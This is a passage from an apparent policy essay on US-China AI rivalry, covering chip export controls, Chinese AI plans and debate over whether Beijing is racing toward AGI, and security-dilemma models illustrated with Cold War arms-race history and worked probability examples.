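All of these steps are compatible with a government that wanted to stay ahead throughout. Neither administration let Nvidia sell its newest chips to Chinese companies, and both spoke of preserving the American lead. As Frieden notes, one actor's goal may be a means to a larger one, and both denial and diffusion can be means of staying ahead. Officials who share that goal can disagree over which works better because they disagree about s and A.

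The H20 reversal, which looks most like inconsistency, also has an explanation of this kind. Washington could have restricted the chip to obtain magnets and lifted the restriction when it got them. The case would then not need domestic politics on Fearon's narrower definition, because a single rational actor might have done the same. The 2026 rule also supports this reading, because closing the rental market lowers s, which makes refusing to sell the best chips more worthwhile. A government that no longer cared about the gap would have had no reason to restrict data centres worldwide.

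Whether the US aim changed depends on what "staying ahead" means. Allowing sales of the H200 while withholding newer chips looks much like the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022. If the aim was only to be ahead, both Biden's and Trump's policies served it. If the aim included the size of the lead, the government changed it in 2022 and changed it back in December 2025, unless the officials who approved the H200 sales believed the sales would not shorten the lead. Bloomberg's report about Huawei suggests that some did.

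One sign that the aim had changed would be a sale that officials approved in return for revenue or good relations, although they expected it to reduce the United States' lead. The delay over Megaspeed may have been such a case. Four agencies reportedly wanted to act, but Lutnick reportedly held back to avoid antagonising China. A defender could answer that the truce protects the rare earth supplies that the American technology industry needs, so preserving it also preserves the lead. But if every concession can count as a way to stay ahead, no policy could show that the aim had changed. The claim that the aim is unchanged is testable only if its supporters state how large a lead the government wants or what it would never trade away.

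Public statements cannot settle this, because officials have good reason to present a change as continuity. BIS called its 2026 rule a "logical extension" of existing controls, and it now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale points out that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it the power to regulate it.

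Internal documents would be better evidence of whether the government's aim changed. Two senior Democrats have demanded that Lutnick preserve records of Nvidia's export licences and related communications, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*, and he has reportedly agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. The records could show what officials believed about Chinese chipmakers when they approved each sale. If those beliefs changed before the policy did, the aim may well have stayed the same. If they stayed the same while the president gave more weight to the fee or the truce, the aim had changed.

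## What the Chinese government wants from AI

American officials who withheld chips from China and those who allowed their sale both described a race between the two countries. That description fits only if China's government also wants to win. If it cares more about growth, domestic chips and political control at home than about reaching AGI first, arms-race models need different payoffs for China, and both governments might get what they want.

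Reporters cannot question Chinese leaders as they question Trump, so outsiders have to infer Beijing's aims from official documents, speeches, spending and how officials treat companies.

### What the documents ask for

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a translation project now based at Stanford University, lists the plan's three goals. China was to catch up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the main global centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

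The planners called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to seize the initiative to protect its security. They also wanted a new source of growth for a slowing economy, and help with an ageing population and strained public services. They expected AI to detect shifts in the public's mood early, which would help maintain "social stability". They admitted that China lacked original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

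Their lists of research topics include human-machine systems whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But none of the three dated steps involves a machine that matches people at most cognitive work.

The State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 mainly promotes the use of AI. It calls for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's CSET. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that officials gave no guidance on how to measure this rate. The initiative covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation, and extends to farm machinery and elderly care. It also promises support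 for new model designs, AI chips and very large computing clusters, but none of its dated targets is for AGI.

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, on 12 March 2026. AI appears in it 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, as the economist Martin Chorzempa noted in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments. In the English translation by Euclera, the government says it will encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A separate list of scientific projects includes "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", under brain science. The planners promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software, but only feasibility studies for the largest computing clusters.

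The defence publisher Janes reported that the plan also gives the army the goal of moving towards "intelligentised" warfare. A public plan is unlikely to describe military AI in much detail, so this plan's emphasis on factories and hospitals probably understates the army's share of the effort.

Xi's speeches to foreign audiences emphasise sharing. In his July address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai (*Full text*, Xi 2026), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and how everyone could benefit from AI as the divide between countries widened. He also warned against creating "new historical injustices". The premier, Li Qiang, had spoken for the government at the conference a year earlier, and *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma 2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, interpreted Xi's attendance as a sign that Beijing was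 making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In November he told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, the Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

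Xi's offers of open models and shared rules are weak evidence of whether he wants to win the AI competition. Both reduce the leader's advantage, so a country that is behind gains from them whatever its ultimate aims. The offers would be stronger evidence if China kept making them after taking the lead.

### "AGI" or "general-purpose AI"

The 2026 plan uses the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which is Chinese institutions' equivalent of AGI, though *tongyong* can also mean suitable for many purposes. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, reads the phrase as "general-purpose AI", which refers to how many uses a system has, while American definitions of AGI usually refer to human-like intelligence. By her reading, today's chatbots are already an early form of it. But the plan is to explore pathways towards it, so the planners probably had a more capable system in mind,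 whichever translation is better.

Translators disagree about the 2017 plan for the same reason. DigiChina translates one of the plan's research topics as "data-driven common AI data models and theories", while the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* has "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". In the first version, "common" describes models that many applications could share. If the second is right, the government was already working towards AGI in 2017. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) is evidently closer to the first reading, since it calls the 2026 plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

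Readers who agree on the translation still disagree about how much the clause matters. In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant noted that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and argued that planners who understood what it would mean would probably have written more. Another replied that five-year plans usually affect which provincial leaders win promotion, so a short clause can still direct money and effort. The annual government work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that Beijing regards AGI as a worthwhile long-term subject of research and not as an urgent goal.

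### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge set out the argument against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. According to a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the strong version of the story assumes that AI can speed up AI research and that, beyond some point, a leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He accepts that such a point is plausible but denies that China is trying to reach AGI first. His objection is compatible with thinking that AGI would matter enormously.

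In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers consider current methods a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they would want it. Their long-term aim is to move the economy away from low-cost exports, which requires companies to adopt AI widely. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large state investment resembling the Manhattan Project. After Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption. They conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies.

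The article makes claims about both Beijing's beliefs and its interests. If Beijing is holding back because its advisers think AGI is distant, it could start racing as soon as they changed their minds, even if its goals stayed the same, whereas a technical breakthrough in California might change little if its leaders do not want AGI. The article supports its claims about beliefs better than its claims about interests, for which its main evidence is that leaders have not declared AGI a goal.

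Investment is harder to conceal. Private investors put $104 billion into American AI start-ups in the first half of 2025, and China has nothing comparable, according to *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. But China may be spending less because it has less to spend, and its developers also lack the best chips. Low spending would show that the Chinese government does not want to match the United States only if it were low relative to China's means.

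Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also cite China's progress on safety, including work on a national AI law and the launch of a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. These steps show that officials take the risks seriously, but a government can do so and still race. The Biden administration required companies to share safety test results while trying to keep as large a lead over China as possible.

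They wrote before the 2026 plan, but some analysts have read it similarly. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* reports as its main finding on AI that Beijing prioritises practical applications across the economy over concentrating on the most advanced models.

### The case that AGI is already the goal

An October 2025 Jamestown Foundation article by an analyst named Johnson makes the fullest case against the view that Beijing has no interest in AGI. Johnson argues that the Communist Party treats advanced research and wide use of AI as parts of one strategy. Wide use brings growth and political support, while breakthroughs give China technology that foreigners cannot withhold. On this view, Beijing's promotion of applications is not evidence that it lacks interest in AGI.

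Johnson traces AGI from local projects to national policy:

- In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.
- In 2023 the city published measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", and the provinces of Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions for AGI applications.
- In April 2025 Shanghai launched an AGI programme with several subfields, such as brain-inspired intelligence and AI for robots.
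- The same month, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.

Xi also sounded more competitive when he spoke to the Politburo in 2018 than he did in Shanghai in 2026. He described AI to the Politburo as a strategic lever for taking the initiative in global technological competition.

The clause in the 2026 plan gives some support to Johnson, who wrote five months before the plan appeared. The clause closely resembles the wording of Beijing city's 2023 measures, which fits the idea that national documents lag behind intentions and include a goal only after local governments have tried it out. Johnson also expected more prescriptive targets for computing power and model capability, but the plan's chapters on computing, models and AI+ contain no numerical target for either.

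The weakest part of Johnson's case is interpreting other terms as references to AGI. Johnson claims that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed ambitions for AGI, though Xi did not use the term. When the industry ministry told companies to develop "general large models" in 2025, Johnson took this as a sign that AGI had entered industrial policy, but the phrase also describes ordinary language models. If any ambitious AI policy counts as pursuit of AGI, no document could show that Beijing was not pursuing it.

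Chinese companies have been more explicit than the government about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said he hopes to create it. Wu Yongming, chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. These statements show that some people in China are trying to build AGI, but they are weaker evidence about the state, because executives have their own reasons to announce large ambitions, including raising money and hiring researchers. Beijing could benefit from their success without having set them the goal.

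Official pressure on companies is more direct evidence of what the government wants. In the spring of 2024, many Chinese companies relied on free models from the American company Meta, which worried China's leaders. One leading AI company told the Wall Street Journal that ten agencies had called it in one month to urge action on Chinese-made models, according to the Hindustan Times version of the report. The government also relaxed regulations, provided money and hurried to install computing power. A month after DeepSeek released its model R1 in early 2025, Xi met Liang and other executives and reportedly told them to concentrate on AI.

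The Chinese government seems to have been in a hurry to get Chinese models that could compete with American ones. The first section described four outcomes: a government leads, draws level, falls behind or sees nobody build superintelligence. The 2024 campaign shows that Beijing strongly dislikes falling behind. It does not show whether Beijing would rather lead than draw level, because a government content to draw level might also have made those ten phone calls.

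The tone has become more confident since then. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that Chinese science policymakers five years earlier worried mostly about being too far behind the United States, and other researchers noticed confidence in the new plan. A government might start trying to win once it believes it can, even if its ranking of the four outcomes has not changed.

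### How ministries, provinces and companies shape the goal

*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets in 2017. The government's plan that year made AI, which companies were already pursuing for profit, a national goal.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese officials feared losing control of information and required companies to test their models for safe answers with as many as 70,000 questions. Chinese executives lobbied against this, and regulators simplified the process. The cyberspace regulator also began to loosen its rules for companies that wanted to train models on computers abroad. These changes are easier to explain if some officials cared more about control and others more about growth, and if the second group gained ground as American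 models improved. A single actor that wanted to lead in AI above all else would have had little reason to impose the rules, and one that cared only about control would not have relaxed them.

Provinces and cities have their own reasons to promote AI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet official targets, often regardless of demand. She cites data from a Chinese state-backed think tank that put China's "cloud utilization rate" at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies that run their own computers instead of using shared cloud services. Under the 2026 plan, the central government reasserts control over where data centres go. Local AGI programmes may partly reflect the same incentives. Anhui's competition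 attracted more than 300 teams and was also a way to attract business, since it offered subsidies to winners that set up in the province. An Anhui official seeking promotion or investment had reason to use the term AGI whether or not anyone in the leadership expected AGI soon.

These officials nevertheless agree on self-reliance, meaning that China should be able to make its most important technologies itself. The technology analyst Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese planners drafted the previous five-year plan before the American chip controls, and that the new plan emphasizes breaking technological bottlenecks more than any before it. But planners had complained about China's weakness in high-end chips as early as 2017. The controls probably strengthened an existing aim by showing how damaging dependence could be.

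Chinese leaders also link AI to China's history. Chinese schoolbooks and officials call the period from the Opium War of 1839 to the Communist victory of 1949 a "century of humiliation", in which industrialised powers defeated and partly occupied the country. The 2017 planners presented AI as a contribution to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". In his 2026 speech, Xi placed AI in a line of technological revolutions after the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which spread from the West. According to the Wall Street Journal, Beijing is convinced that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's return to power.

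This memory might affect policy by changing officials' beliefs, making them think foreigners are more likely to use technology against China. Or it could change their interests, making them value independence for its own sake, even when dependence would be cheaper and safe. Officials would build Chinese chips in either case. But if foreign suppliers became reliable, only officials who valued independence for its own sake would keep paying for it.

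Particular events have made these motives more urgent. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, in Wuzhen, China. The State Council issued its AI plan two months later. The match gave officials who wanted more money a vivid example of what foreigners could do, but it cannot have been the origin of the policy, because the plan refers to an earlier three-year AI programme.

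DeepSeek's success had the opposite emotional effect. Li Qiang reportedly told officials, "China finally has a model it can be proud of." The state did not create DeepSeek, which developed R1 mostly with money from Liang's own hedge fund. But the company's success changed the government's view of what China could do and led it to increase its support for AI.

### American chips that Beijing did not want

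After Washington agreed in July 2025 to license the H20 again, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. If China's government were racing to AGI and short of computing power, it should have welcomed American chips. The evidence that Beijing discouraged purchases comes from press reports, which leave open how firm the instructions were and how many companies followed them, so it is safer to treat them as pressure than as a ban.

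Other, better-documented policies also favour Chinese products. According to Charles Sun of Yale, in the DigiChina forum, the finance ministry has proposed that government bodies treat Chinese products as 20 per cent cheaper than they are when comparing bids. If a foreign chip cost 100, a Chinese chip of similar quality would win at any price below 125. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips.

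Suppose Beijing is deciding whether to let companies buy American chips. Let p be the probability it assigns to AGI deciding the competition before Chinese chips catch up. Let G be what China gains from the extra computing power if that happens, and H the harm to its own chip industry if it does not. Allowing the purchases is better if pG is greater than (1 − p)H. If G is 10 and H is 2, p has to be above one in six. If Beijing values chip independence enough to make H 10, with G unchanged, p has to be above one half.

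A government that turned the chips down might therefore think AGI unlikely to come soon, or might value independence highly. It might also doubt that the supply would last, since Washington had stopped H20 sales only three months before allowing them again. If Beijing saw an even chance of another halt, G would fall to 5 and the threshold would rise from one in six to two in seven. Officials may also have feared that foreign chips contained backdoors, or wanted to bargain for better chips.

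The episode does not show that Beijing wanted less computing power. Regulators had made it easier to train models abroad, and some state-run data centres contained restricted American chips that local authorities had bought through underground channels, according to the Wall Street Journal. The H20 was also a weak chip, so China gave up less by refusing it than it would by refusing the far stronger H200. The number of H200s that Chinese officials let companies buy is a stricter test of how they weigh speed against independence.

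Americans who wanted to withhold chips from China expected it to take as many as it could get. Lutnick, who wanted to sell the H20, expected Chinese developers to become dependent on it. Neither prediction accounted for the Chinese government limiting its own companies' purchases to protect a domestic industry, although the 2017 plan had already named high-end chips as a weakness.

### How much public documents can reveal

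Chinese government plans are partly instructions to companies and officials. If Beijing wanted thousands of them to work towards AGI, it would have to tell them, so the lack of a dated AGI target is reasonable evidence against a campaign on that scale. It is much weaker evidence against a small secret project, because Beijing would not announce one in a five-year plan.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is racing to AGI. She thinks a racing government would leave AGI out of its targets half the time, to avoid alarming Washington, and that a government with other priorities would do so nine times out of ten. If she finds no AGI target, she should lower her estimate that Beijing is racing to 36 per cent. But if she thinks a racing government would always hide its aim, the absence of a target should raise her estimate slightly, to 53 per cent. Two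 careful readers of the same documents can therefore revise their estimates in opposite directions because they disagree about how a racing government would behave.

Private remarks help a little more. But the accounts of what Li and Xi told officials and executives come from people familiar with those conversations, who may have been selective, and the remarks concern competition and national pride more than AGI. The leaders also may not have settled the question among themselves. Costigan interprets a clause in the 2026 plan to mean that Beijing wants researchers to pursue AGI without staking the country's future on it, but an undecided leadership would write much the same clause.

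The government's decisions about scarce resources would reveal more about its aims than another speech. China does not have enough advanced chips to meet demand, so officials have to choose between giving a few developers enough to train the largest possible models and spreading the chips among factories, hospitals and local governments. If the very large clusters under feasibility study are built and the government reserves them for one or two companies such as DeepSeek, that would be hard to reconcile with a policy aimed mainly at wide use.

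## How rivals change each other's interests

Chinese officials study American chip rules and speeches for signs of what Washington intends, and American officials study Chinese plans for the same reason. Each government acts on its conclusions, and the other then interprets those actions. These exchanges might change only what the governments believe about each other, or they might also change what each wants.

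### Steps that look like threats

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. It can arise between two states even if neither is aggressive. A state that arms only to protect itself also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the motive, so it arms as well, and the first state then feels less safe than before.

Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained why the dilemma is worse in some periods than in others. If defending is easier than attacking, a state can protect itself without frightening others. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying defensive weapons. The dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapons look the same.

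AI seems to meet the second of these conditions, since a model like Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws, can help one user repair them and another break in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that governments cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each might enter a crisis expecting to win.

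Whether AI favours attack is less clear. Rendall and his co-authors cite analysts who fear that it could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or help to build an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon replies that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. If he is right, nuclear powers have less to fear from a rival's lead in AI, and the dilemma is milder than claims of decisive advantage imply.

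### Firmness that provokes, weakness that invites

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two accounts of how conflicts start. In the spiral model, firmness causes conflict because each side's threats frighten the other into making threats of its own, as many historians think happened before the First World War. In the deterrence model, firmness prevents war, which comes when an aggressor concludes that its opponents are weak or irresolute, as Hitler did in the 1930s.

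Jervis thought that people who disagreed about policy towards the Soviet Union mostly disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted. The payoffs below, which are illustrative and not his, show why. A frightened rival has the payoffs of the coordination game from the section on arms-race models. An opportunist would most like to race alone, but would rather give way than race against an equal.

| Payoff to the rival | Frightened rival | Opportunist |
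|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 0 |
| **Its best reply to restraint** | Hold back | Race |
| **Its best reply to racing** | Race | Hold back |

Suppose a government with the frightened rival's payoffs has to move first, and the other side sees the move before replying. Let q be the probability that the other side is frightened rather than opportunistic. Restraint is worth 3q on average, because an opportunist would take advantage of it and leave the government with 0. Racing is worth q + 2(1 − q) on average. Restraint is better only if q is above one half, so two officials with the same goals can recommend opposite policies if one puts q at 0.4 and the other at 0.6.

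A rival's conduct may not show whether it is frightened or opportunistic. A frightened rival will race if it expects its opponent to race, but an opportunist will also race if it expects its opponent to hold back. Jervis found that leaders make this judgment harder for themselves because they assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. If the other side arms anyway, they conclude that it must be planning an attack.

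### What one hostile speech can do

In the coordination game, restraint is the better choice only if p, the probability that the rival will race, is below one half. If a government starts with p at 0.3, restraint has an expected value of 2.1 and racing 1.7, so the government holds back.

The rival's leader now declares that his country will dominate AI at any cost. Suppose that a government bent on racing would say this with probability 0.9, and a government willing to hold back would say it with probability 0.3, perhaps to please voters. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the rival will race is

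(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 0.56.

Restraint is now worth about 1.31 to the listening government and racing about 1.44, so it races. The speaker may have been willing to hold back and started with the same doubts about the listener. If so, and if it thinks a committed racer is three times as likely to speed up as a government willing to hold back, seeing the listener speed up raises its estimate that the listener is a committed racer from 0.3 to 0.56, and it races too. The speech has then started a race between two governments that would both have preferred mutual restraint.

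Neither government's interests have changed. Each still ranks mutual restraint first and would stop if it were sure the other had stopped.

The result depends on how often peaceful governments make such speeches. If a government willing to hold back would make the same speech with probability 0.6, the listener's estimate that it faces a racer rises only from 0.3 to 0.39, and it goes on holding back. To change that decision, a racer has to be at least two and a third times as likely to make the speech as a government willing to hold back. American politicians use the language of winning against China to argue for copyright exemptions, power stations and lighter regulation. A Chinese analyst who knew this should change their estimate little on hearing it again, while one who took such speeches as plain statements of military intent would change it a great deal.

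The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. A friendly speech does not change the estimate if a racer would be just as likely to make it. An offer to let foreign inspectors into data centres would lower the estimate from 0.56 to about 0.2 if a racer would make it with probability 0.1 and a restrained government with probability 0.5. Gestures are persuasive when making them would be worse for an insincere government than for a sincere one.

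### When hostility changes the aim

Repeated hostility can also change the payoffs. In the section on national identity, a government's payoff was its own result plus w times its rival's result, with a negative w representing hostility. Applying this formula to the coordination game gives a government 3 + 3w for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 2w for holding back alone and 1 + w for mutual racing.

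A little hostility makes a government less tolerant of risk. At w = −0.1, it holds back only if p is below 0.39, whereas an indifferent government holds back whenever p is below 0.5. Once w falls below −1/3, racing is the better reply even to a rival that is certain to hold back. At w = −0.5, mutual restraint is worth 1.5 and racing alone is worth 2.

This suggests a way to tell the two kinds of change apart. A government that races only because it fears its rival should stop when it sees convincing proof of the rival's restraint. If it keeps racing, its interest has changed, or it had wanted to win all along. Rivals rarely offer each other such proof, so the test is hard to run. A government with p at 0.45 and w at −0.1 races, and so does an indifferent one with p at 0.56. An observer who sees only the race cannot tell which of them would stop if an inspection proved the rival's restraint.

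Hostility could lower w in the way Wendt describes, if leaders and citizens come to see the other country's losses as gains. It could also lower w through domestic politics. Each round of competition creates agencies, contracts and careers that depend on a rival, and people with a stake in them gain influence over the next decision. In that case, w could fall even if few individuals changed what they want.

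### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite in October. In November the Gaither committee, which advised President Eisenhower, warned that American bombers might soon be almost defenceless against a surprise missile attack. It recommended raising the planned number of American intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

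Satellite photographs then showed that the gap favoured the United States. In June 1961 an American intelligence estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. The National Intelligence Estimate of 21 September cut this to between 10 and 25, and the true number was even smaller. Khrushchev had made the speech a dangerous rival would make, but Americans had not allowed enough for the possibility that a weak rival would make it too.

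The American build-up did not slow once officials learned the truth, which suggests that false belief was not its only cause. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and more than 600 missiles on submarines. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967 that the Soviet Union had had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, so the United States had insured itself against that. He added that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known Moscow's actual plans, and that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one.

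A realist can accept almost all of McNamara's speech, even though it describes a spiral. Uncertainty about what a rival may do later is one of Mearsheimer's five assumptions, and by his theory an American government that could not rule out a Soviet build-up was right to prepare for one. A realist would also expect the Soviet Union to seek equality as soon as it had the means, whatever Washington did. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) instead attributes American force levels to pressure on the administration from the Air Force and its allies in Congress. Only Ball's account readily explains why new information about the Soviet Union had so little effect on those levels.

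The missile gap is good evidence that boasts and bad estimates can help start a build-up, and that correcting them may not stop it. It gives little reason to think that either government changed how it ranked outcomes, because each wanted at least not to be behind, before and after 1961.

### Arms-control experts and Gorbachev

The Soviet Union later became much less hostile, and some scholars credit ideas that crossed between the two countries. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces one of these ideas to a group of American scientists and strategists of the late 1950s and early 1960s, many of them at RAND, Harvard and MIT. They argued that two enemies able to destroy each other share an interest in preventing war. They also concluded that defending cities against missiles would be dangerous, which many people found perverse. A country that felt protected might be tempted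 to strike first, and its rival, fearing this, might strike before the defence was ready.

Adler describes how members of the group took these ideas into the Kennedy administration and explained them to Soviet scientists at international meetings. At a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected the American case against missile defence because he could not see what was wrong with protecting people. But five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two defended sites.

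Adler sees this as a case in which experts changed how governments understood their interests. In the stricter sense of "interests" used here, most of the change was in beliefs about means. Soviet leaders wanted their country to survive in both 1967 and 1972, but by 1972 they had come to think that a missile defence would make survival less likely. Realists can explain this shift without experts. By 1969 the United States had decided to deploy its own defence, using technology that Moscow had reason to think superior, and attackers could overwhelm any defence of the time by building more warheads. The Soviet Union therefore had good grounds to limit a race it expected to lose.

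Mikhail Gorbachev went much further after he took power in 1985. He argued, as part of his "new thinking," that a superpower could not make itself safe by making the other one afraid, which is the lesson of the security dilemma. Western advocates of "common security" had argued this for some years, and one of his advisers on the United States, Georgy Arbatov, had served with some of them on an international commission. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a year and a half while American tests continued. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, he agreed to destroy 1,846 Soviet missiles in exchange for 846 American ones. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops.

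Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) treats steps such as signing the 1987 missile treaty as costly signals, which a government planning aggression would be unlikely to send. Suppose an American official in 1985 put the chance that the Soviet Union was aggressive at 0.8, and thought an aggressive government was only a quarter as likely as a peaceful one to sign the treaty. The signing would lower the estimate to 0.5, and a second signal of the same strength would lower it to 0.2. Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, but when reporters in Moscow reminded him of this in 1988, he said he had been talking about another era.

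Americans could have changed their beliefs in this way without changing what they wanted. The case for a changed interest is stronger on the Soviet side, above all in 1989, when Gorbachev let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe without sending troops. His predecessors had used force to keep control of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so they had judged control of the region to be worth the consequences.

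Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), argue that the Soviet Union's commitments had become more expensive to maintain. Soviet growth had been slowing for decades, the army and the empire consumed a huge share of economic output, and the country was cut off from the international production networks that were making its rivals richer. On this account, Gorbachev wanted a strong Soviet Union, as his predecessors had, and cut commitments it could no longer afford. They add that many Soviet hardliners also accepted the need to retrench. Their argument explains why the Soviet Union retrenched better than it explains how far it went. A government that was only saving money could have kept more control over its allies or demanded more for each concession.

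### Could American talk of a race create one?

Rendall and his co-authors fear that the United States may start a spiral with China. They think Beijing is probably not racing to superintelligence now but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. In their view, only Washington appears to be promoting that idea so far. They accept that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

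The best-known report of such an effect comes from a Chinese participant at a 2025 Shanghai conference, who said the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. This would be a spiral that runs through the rival's domestic politics. Imagine 100 officials, of whom 52 favour binding safety rules and 48 do not. If an American declaration persuades four of the 52 that the drawbacks of such rules now outweigh the benefits, 52 officials oppose the rules and 48 favour them. The government as a whole now prefers speed to caution, though only four officials have changed their minds.

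One remark is weak evidence for this. The speaker had reason to blame Washington for a setback that may have had Chinese causes, and did not describe a particular rule that failed. China's later actions were mixed. In the eight months after the Action Plan, Beijing promoted the use of AI in factories and public services, discouraged purchases of American chips and adopted a five-year plan that mentions general AI without a date for it. None of this suggests that American rhetoric had frightened Beijing into a race.

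The warning also depends on Beijing being closer to the frightened rival than to the opportunist. Someone who thought China would exploit any pause could accept every fact Rendall and his co-authors cite and still recommend firmness. They also suggest that the United States should share research on keeping AI under control even if China offers nothing in return, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing this research would make sense whichever kind of rival China is, provided it did not also help China build more capable systems.

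### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Official AI talks between the two countries are another test, because they have gone on long enough for each government to revise its view of the other. If a government's interests have changed, it should accept a sacrifice that it had earlier refused. A change in its beliefs should follow new information, and a change in its tactics should follow a change in what it could get.

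Biden and Xi began the talks in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about a channel for AI emergencies, and the two presidents authorised a diplomatic effort. The United States had tightened its chip controls the month before, which gave Beijing another reason to want a meeting.

American officials arrived in Geneva the following spring with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. If they thought a hostile Washington was as likely as a friendly one to make such a proposal, hearing it could not have changed their view of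 American intentions. Sullivan also thought that the Chinese found extreme risks abstract because they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming.

Kosygin had been just as unmoved at Glassboro, and a treaty followed within five years. But his government changed course after years of talks between experts and when the United States was about to deploy the weapon the treaty would limit, so the precedent does not show that patient explanation alone would have been enough.

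In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". The agreement probably didn't require either government to change what it wanted, because no head of government is likely to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without his approval, and neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Each side may have learned a little about what the other would say in public.

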